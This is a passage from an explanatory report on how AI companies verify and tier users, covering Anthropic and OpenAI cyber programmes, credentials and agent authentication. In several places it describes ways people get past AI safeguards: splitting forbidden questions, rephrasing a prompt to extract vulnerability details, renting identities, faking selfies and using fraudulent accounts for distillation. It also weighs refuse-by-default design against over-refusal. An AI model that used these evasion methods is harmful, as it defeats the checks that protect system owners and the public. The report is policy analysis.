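Google justified the plan with its finding that apps from the wider internet contained over 50 times as much malware as those in its store. But the store also scans apps and removes bad ones, so identity checks can't account for the whole difference. No results from the first four countries seem to be available yet. A useful study would compare infections there with those in similar countries without the rule, and check whether criminals had begun using borrowed developer accounts.

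The plan also worried honest developers who give software away and don't want to register with Google. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free apps, warned that the rule could shut it down. Google later promised a simpler account for students and hobbyists, and a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after several warnings. The option to install unverified apps preserves some choice, but a fraudster on the phone may be able to talk a victim through the warnings.

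### Forged documents and borrowed people

All of these checks assume that the document is real and belongs to the person presenting it. Image generators have made both assumptions less reliable. A criminal can alter a picture of a document, generate a face to go with it, or replace his own face during a video call.

A *morph* is a photo that blends two people's faces so that both can pass as the owner of one document. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines on detecting morphs. The best systems caught up to 100% of morphs made with a program they had been trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. With unfamiliar programs, detection could fall well below 40%. Comparing the suspect photo with a new one taken in person was more consistent, detecting between 72% and 90% of morphs. A company that checks people only through their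 own phones doesn't have a comparison photo it can trust in the same way.

Criminals can use a real person's identity instead of forging one. In June 2025, the US Justice Department described a scheme in which North Korean workers and their helpers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 companies. Checking the names and documents against official records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they belonged to real people. Monitoring would have been more likely to reveal it, for example by showing that several employees' laptops were running in the same house.

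### What honest users pay

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. About 850 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's 2021 data. Around half are children, and many of the adults live in poor countries where an AI agent might be the only affordable help with a form or a legal problem. Other people have documents in a former name, or lost theirs while fleeing a war.

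Banks sometimes refuse people who do have documents, because they belong to a group that looks risky. This practice is called *de-risking*. Suppose a small charity would earn a bank €500 a year, but checking its payments properly would cost €2,000. The bank loses money if it does the checks and risks a fine if it doesn't, so it closes the account. In 2013, Barclays told many of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, that it would stop serving them. Many Somali families in Britain used Dahabshiil to send money to relatives.

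Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between stopping dirty money, protecting civil liberties and giving people access to banks, but they think the current system could improve on all three before it had to trade one off against another. De-risking, in which banks drop whole groups of customers, follows naturally from accepting or rejecting customers without investigating them. An AI company could similarly find it cheaper to refuse every independent security researcher than to identify the genuine ones.

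Anyone who passes the check has to trust the company with the evidence. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had submitted the photos to appeal a decision about their age. A leaked ID is harder to remedy than a stolen password because people can't change their face or date of birth.

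Others will stay away for lawful reasons. Someone with a violent husband, an embarrassing illness or a complaint about her employer may not want her questions linked to her passport. The drop in posting in South Korea suggests that this effect can be large enough to measure, even when only the website knows the user's name. A company won't receive complaints from people who never signed up, so it can easily overlook this problem.

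### Proving one fact at a time

A company can reduce these drawbacks by checking identity only before risky actions, deleting the documents afterwards, and accepting a deposit or a letter from a community organisation instead of a passport. It can also have another company do the check and report only whether the person passed. This moves the sensitive data somewhere safer but also puts the records of many services in one place.

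With *privacy-preserving credentials*, a government office or bank checks someone's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When a website needs to know whether she is over 18, the phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential with a qualifying birth date, without revealing the date or her name. EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallets are supposed to let people share single facts in this way.

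The same method can limit each person to one account without identifying anyone. The credential contains a secret number *s* that never leaves the phone. For each service *d*, the phone calculates a code *c* = *f*(*s*, *d*) and proves that it calculated the code from the number in a valid credential. The same person always gets the same code for a given service, so someone who has been banned can't register again. The codes for different services look unrelated, so a refund company and a medical chatbot can't discover that they have the same customer. Each code is a modern version of the irreplaceable but anonymous name that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

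Such a credential doesn't prove what the user intends to do. A virus researcher could add a signed statement from her laboratory, but in a small field even an anonymous statement may reveal who she is. The refund company also couldn't take a fraudster to court unless someone could uncover his name. If a judge can order this, the system needs a record of users' identities, which a hacker or a future government could misuse.

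People can also lend or sell their credentials. A fraudster who wants sixty accounts would need sixty willing people, but an AI agent could then run all the accounts without their further help. Limiting each credential to one phone makes this harder, but people whose phones break need replacement credentials. If the replacement has a new secret number, anyone who has been banned can report their phone lost and start again. If it has the old number, someone has to keep a copy, and a thief who gets that copy can work out the person's code at every service.

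Better privacy could lead to more checks. Few shops would ask for a passport before showing their refund policy, because most customers would leave. If a proof takes one tap and reveals almost nothing, many more websites may require one, and people without a document or a suitable phone will be shut out of sites that used to let everyone in.

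## How do AI companies verify and tier their users now?

Vaccine researchers need to know which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but the same knowledge could help someone design a virus that antibodies miss. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed that AI models give such information only to people who have proved who they are or what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI now run similar programmes for cybersecurity, and both also check the identities of some ordinary users.

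### Restricted answers for verified users

In Wybitul's design, a company and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, then decide which credential each category requires. In the biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, instructions for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The ID check would cost less than $2 per person and mainly give investigators a trail to follow. The certificate helps check a user's purpose, because people get one to handle dangerous germs at work.

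A classifier checks each answer against the categories. If the answer clearly belongs to a restricted category and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and tells her which proof she needs. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model answer but log more detail and review the answer before she sees it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter limits.

Wybitul wants the system to refuse doubtful requests by default because attackers can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. A model that won't explain how to hide a virus from the immune system may still answer ten textbook questions whose answers together explain it. Attackers can get past a filter by wording their requests carefully, but they can't get a biosafety certificate that way.

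Wybitul also argues that verification can only reduce over-refusal, as long as the company asks for it only where the model would otherwise have refused. The vaccine researcher can accept the refusal, as before, or prove who she is and get her answer. The logic is sound, but a company may not keep to the condition. Once it has a system for verifying users, it can easily require verification for more topics, and Wybitul favours doing so for pathogens to make question-splitting harder. Some people would then need a credential for answers they used to get without one.

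Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But that is an average over all users, and most of those queries probably come from biologists, doctors and students. A virologist might face the check every working day.

The proposal is untested. Classifiers will misjudge some answers, and some dangerous knowledge is also essential for ordinary work. Some countries may not offer a given certificate, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. The system would also link people's names to their most sensitive questions.

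Google DeepMind described user vetting in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If a model has dangerous capabilities, the company can restrict them to vetted groups of users and particular uses. It treats this as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring, training the model to refuse, and security against model theft.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The *Cyber Verification Program*, which Anthropic revised in October 2026, loosens the company's cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. Nobody needs approval to review code, fix known flaws or sort security alerts, but security workers need it for tasks the safeguards block, such as confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw.

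Defense Access covers work that protects systems, such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. It is the only tier that individuals can join, including volunteers who maintain free software and people who look for bugs for rewards. Individuals must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work.

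Red Team Access adds *penetration testing*, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 users. The evidence depends on the applicant:

- A testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report.
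- A company's own testing team needs proof that the company runs a serious security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of the team's skill.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is sensible because an AI agent could write a convincing profile in seconds.

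Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that banks use to send each other money. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. To apply, an organisation must show that it has permission to test these systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Like OpenAI's rule about the spherical bomb, the ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose stops only people who admit their purpose. The programme leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards unchanged, so it would not help the vaccine researcher in Wybitul's example.

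A well-credentialed tester can still attack a system without permission, so Anthropic also monitors members. It keeps their data for this purpose, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models and uses the programme only internally. Members must also protect their accounts. Red Team applicants, for instance, must attest that they run background checks and use devices the organisation controls, and Anthropic relies partly on these attestations.

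Approval covers work on the member's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the looser safeguards for clients needs separate approval for each service. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own instructions to the model.

Anthropic has used a similar method to help people without any approval. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can steer a model directly. Business customers can have Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, scan their code in the background. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos for a program that exploits the flaws. The output leaves out more of what attackers need than of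 what defenders need. The rule that customers may scan only code they own is still important, because a list of flaws would help an attacker who submitted someone else's code.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI offers its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company introduced the first member organisations and argued that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

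Daybreak Blue resembles Defense Access, and individuals can apply if they are at least 18. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, though some individuals have access as an exception.

The tiers also differ in which models refuse less often. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but they get the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Red members get fewer refusals on Astra and can also use a specialised model called GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

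The looser settings are off by default even after approval, and an administrator has to enable them for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the employee then has to turn them on with a switch before making a request. Her routine work therefore stays under the ordinary safeguards, which limits the damage from mistakes. The switch wouldn't stop someone who had taken over her session, since they could turn it on too.

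To make such thefts harder, OpenAI requires individual members to use a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy to another device. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to register one. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had reported an earlier deadline of September 1. It also says the identity check combines a government ID with other signals, such as the health of the user's device. Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic, runs the check.

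The key protects well against someone who tricks a member into revealing her password. It does little against a member who wants to share his account, because he can log in himself and pass on other people's requests. OpenAI bans sharing accounts, reselling access, and building that access into products for customers. If a company approved 1,000 testers and one of them sold access to 200 strangers, one in six people using the verified accounts would be someone the company had never checked.

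This is how the tiers compared in December 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
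| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems | 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with some exceptions | Advanced authorised tests, vulnerability research | Not stated | Not stated |

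Neither company grants access just because a customer pays. OpenAI warns that a contract doesn't guarantee access, and it considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general and how risky the applicant seems. These criteria probably favour large organisations. Of the 17 companies OpenAI named as early participants in April, eight were banks or investment firms. But OpenAI also gave grants to smaller security companies and set aside $10 million in credits for security work.

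### Identity checks on ordinary users

Most people will never apply for these programmes, but some have to prove their identity anyway. Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Users may face a check if they connect from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude or resell access without permission. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives broader reasons, including the use of certain capabilities and routine checks of the platform.

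Anthropic changed its privacy policy in July to cover these checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* describes the change as part of an enhanced appeals process for flagged accounts. Used this way, an ID request is a step-up check that gives an honest user a chance to clear herself. The new policy covers only consumer accounts, because business customers have separate terms.

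Persona stores the documents and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic will use the data only to confirm identity and not to train its models. Anthropic accepts only physical documents, not digital IDs such as driver's licences stored on a phone. A European with a digital identity wallet therefore can't use it to prove one fact on its own to Anthropic, and has to send a picture of a whole physical document instead.

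OpenAI also occasionally asks some users for a government ID to make sure they are eligible for its services, and it makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Adults whom its age-prediction system mistakes for teenagers may also have to prove their age.

Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee that a user will keep her account. In October, several Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded Russian passports. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. As Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) points out, Anthropic's rules on supported countries don't mention citizenship. Anthropic hadn't commented on the complaints. In a letter to one banned user, it cited "a large number of signals" but didn't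 name the rule he had broken.

These complaints come from people who lost their accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Some users who verified with Chinese passports kept their accounts, while one told EconoTimes that he passed a check on October 31, faced another on November 12 and then lost his account.

Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it treats a Russian passport as a sign that someone lives in Russia. If it does, the signal is a poor one, because a passport shows citizenship and the Russians who may use Claude are those who live elsewhere. A residence permit, visa or local lease would be better evidence. By November 12, Anthropic had published no figures on how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

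### How can a website tell whom an agent acts for?

AI companies learn about their users from these checks, but a shop that receives a refund claim from an agent doesn't see the results. Several newer systems let an agent prove something about itself or its user to the websites it visits.

Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed the most complete version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends the technology that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. The customer has a digital token that identifies her, and the agent has one that describes what it is and who runs it. She signs a *delegation token* that links the two and limits what the agent may do, such as filing one claim with one shop before Friday. The shop can check the signatures, reject anything outside those limits, and hold her responsible for what the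 agent does within them.

A simpler system identifies only the company that runs the agent. The company creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so a thief can't use it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, introduced a category for "signed agents" in August of that year.

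A signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but the kettle owner and the man with three hundred false claims can both use that agent. A shop that relies on the signature therefore depends on OpenAI to control its users. The signature could still be useful, because the shop can complain to OpenAI about a false claim or block an agent that sends too many.

Payment systems built for AI agents include information about the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent and to the customer's permission. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs a message stating its intended action and which customer it represents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed instructions called *mandates*. If the customer is present, she signs for the exact items and price. Otherwise,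 the agent relies on a mandate she signed earlier, which sets conditions such as a maximum price.

It is hard to tell how widely shops use these systems. Google announced its protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, but customers were not necessarily using it. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, compared with the hundreds of millions of ordinary payments Visa handles each day. Agents have presumably made far more purchases since then, but no public figures seem to exist on how many shops check agents' identities or whether those shops have less fraud.

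The payment systems also help only when somebody pays. The council complaints office would need something else, such as an anonymous code that the agent's maker gives each user. But a resident with accounts at ten AI companies would have ten codes unless the companies checked identities and shared a way to recognise the same person.

### What do the results show?

The best figures on benefits come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give organisations that protect critical software early access to Mythos. These organisations had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic itself found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects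 the true impact to be at least five times larger, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners.

This is strong evidence that the tools are useful to defenders. It doesn't show how much the special access added, because nobody has published what the same organisations would have found with ordinary models. Flaws also have to be disclosed and fixed after they are found. EconoTimes reports that a ledger of Anthropic's findings had 7,349 entries on November 2, of which 5,087 were marked as disclosed and only 217 as fixed.

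Glasswing's results can't show whether the new application process works, because Anthropic chose the partners for that small programme. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many applications it rejects, how many rejections are mistakes, or how often approved members misuse their access. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether verification reduces harm or mainly adds paperwork.

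The companies could find out more without revealing anything that would help attackers. They could have independent reviewers reassess a random sample of rejected applications and report the share of approved members they later removed for misuse. They could also hire testers to apply under invented identities, as the shell-company researchers did.

Some problems are already clear. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. OpenAI removed access from some Blue members after discovering a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Someone could lose an important tool while investigating a break-in, despite having done nothing wrong. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak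 is also unavailable in some regions.

People who work alone face a lasting disadvantage. An independent penetration tester can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but she can't apply as an individual for the tier that covers her main work. Registering a business may not be enough, because unless her firm has a credential that Anthropic accepts as sufficient by itself, it needs two certified testers. Her clients can hire a larger firm instead, so she may lose business because of the rule even if she is the better tester.

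### Rented identities and copied models

Identity checks have also created a market for people who can pass them. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes advertisements for Claude accounts registered to people in Indonesia. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription, and the sellers didn't promise that they would escape a ban. In a viral post, a man claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete the face check. Nobody has confirmed his story, but the advertisements suggest that others had a similar idea.

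Others try to fake the documents with AI. Antipov reports complaints on Chinese-language forums about the quality of these fakes, and warnings that their makers may be collecting customers' photos. Persona rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across all the companies it serves. Of these attempts, 76.5% involved no AI-generated image. These figures cover only the fraud that Persona caught, so they may understate how often good AI fakes succeed.

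AI companies also worry about *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (袁, *Claude封号简史*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-account limit would therefore have done little unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary customers. Anthropic had a better chance of noticing what the accounts had in common, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

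Requiring an ID for every account would have raised the cost, but perhaps not by enough. At the lowest advertised price, 24,000 verified accounts would cost 8.4 million yuan (about $1.2 million), or roughly half a yuan per exchange, which a large AI developer could afford. Recruiting 24,000 people would be harder than paying them, and would give investigators many more chances to discover the scheme.

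AI companies also earn money from customers who break their rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the filing for Anthropic's share sale that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That would be $1.65 billion to $2.3 billion, based on 袁's figure of about $33 billion in revenue for the period.

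This doesn't mean that 5% to 7% of Claude's users are dangerous, because heavy users bring in more revenue and a programmer who does harmless work from an unsupported country still breaks the rules. But it gives Anthropic a reason to enforce some rules slowly. Anthropic has at least disclosed this conflict to investors by warning that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue growth. Refunding customers or giving the money to victims of abuse would reduce the incentive, though either would be hard to administer.

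### Who decides who gets the strongest tools?

Many people will accept limits on who can use an AI system's best hacking abilities, but it is less obvious that a private company should set those limits. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a programme member's access "at any time in our sole discretion". An independent tester it rejects can reapply after seven days, but the programme offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

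Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. It sells its own tool for finding flaws in code, and it decides which security firms may build rival services on its least restricted models. Nothing suggests that it has turned down a competitor to protect its own tool, but a rejected competitor would have no way to know, because the company doesn't publish its decisions.

The US government's role adds another problem. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access has to accept that US officials may learn which of its systems it wants to test. If its country is on bad terms with the US government, the company can hardly expect a neutral review, even though the people it serves need reliable power as much as anyone else.

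In a far more direct intervention, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October analysis published by Lawfare calls the resulting arrangements a licensing system in practice, although the White House had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Amazon's researchers triggered the dispute by rephrasing a question to get one of the models, Fable, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities. The article warned that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. If those customers do switch, American verification rules will cover fewer of the people they are meant to check.

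The companies' best reply is that blocking everyone would be worse for most of the people who complain. Without the programmes, the independent tester, the hospital and the bank would all get the same refusals as an anonymous user. Verification gives at least some defenders more access. Companies could instead remove the restriction for everyone, but attackers would then have the tools that found 129,000 flaws for defenders before most of those flaws were fixed.

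This last argument supports giving defenders a head start that ends once they have had time to use it. Anthropic has moved in that direction, offering Mythos only to selected organisations in April but letting individuals apply for it through Defense Access by October. The small number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger suggests that defenders may need more time than the companies planned. But if attackers can soon get similar abilities from open models, the head start will end anyway.

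The comparison between AI user verification and the licensing of other dangerous tools is only partly convincing. Governments decide who may buy explosives or dispense strong drugs, and few people object to the principle. But in many countries, those systems rest on published laws, officials have to give reasons, and applicants can go to court. An AI company's verification programme offers much less protection against mistakes and favouritism.

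The case for strict selection is strongest for the most dangerous uses, such as attacking a power grid's control systems. Few teams need to do this, one impostor could do enormous damage, and the government probably knows better than Anthropic who runs the grid. The case is weaker for ordinary penetration testing, where many qualified people work alone and open models already provide some of the same help. An AI company could give an independent tester access for one client's systems at a time, after the client had proved control of them and confirmed the job. The company then wouldn't have to decide whether to trust the tester with other work.
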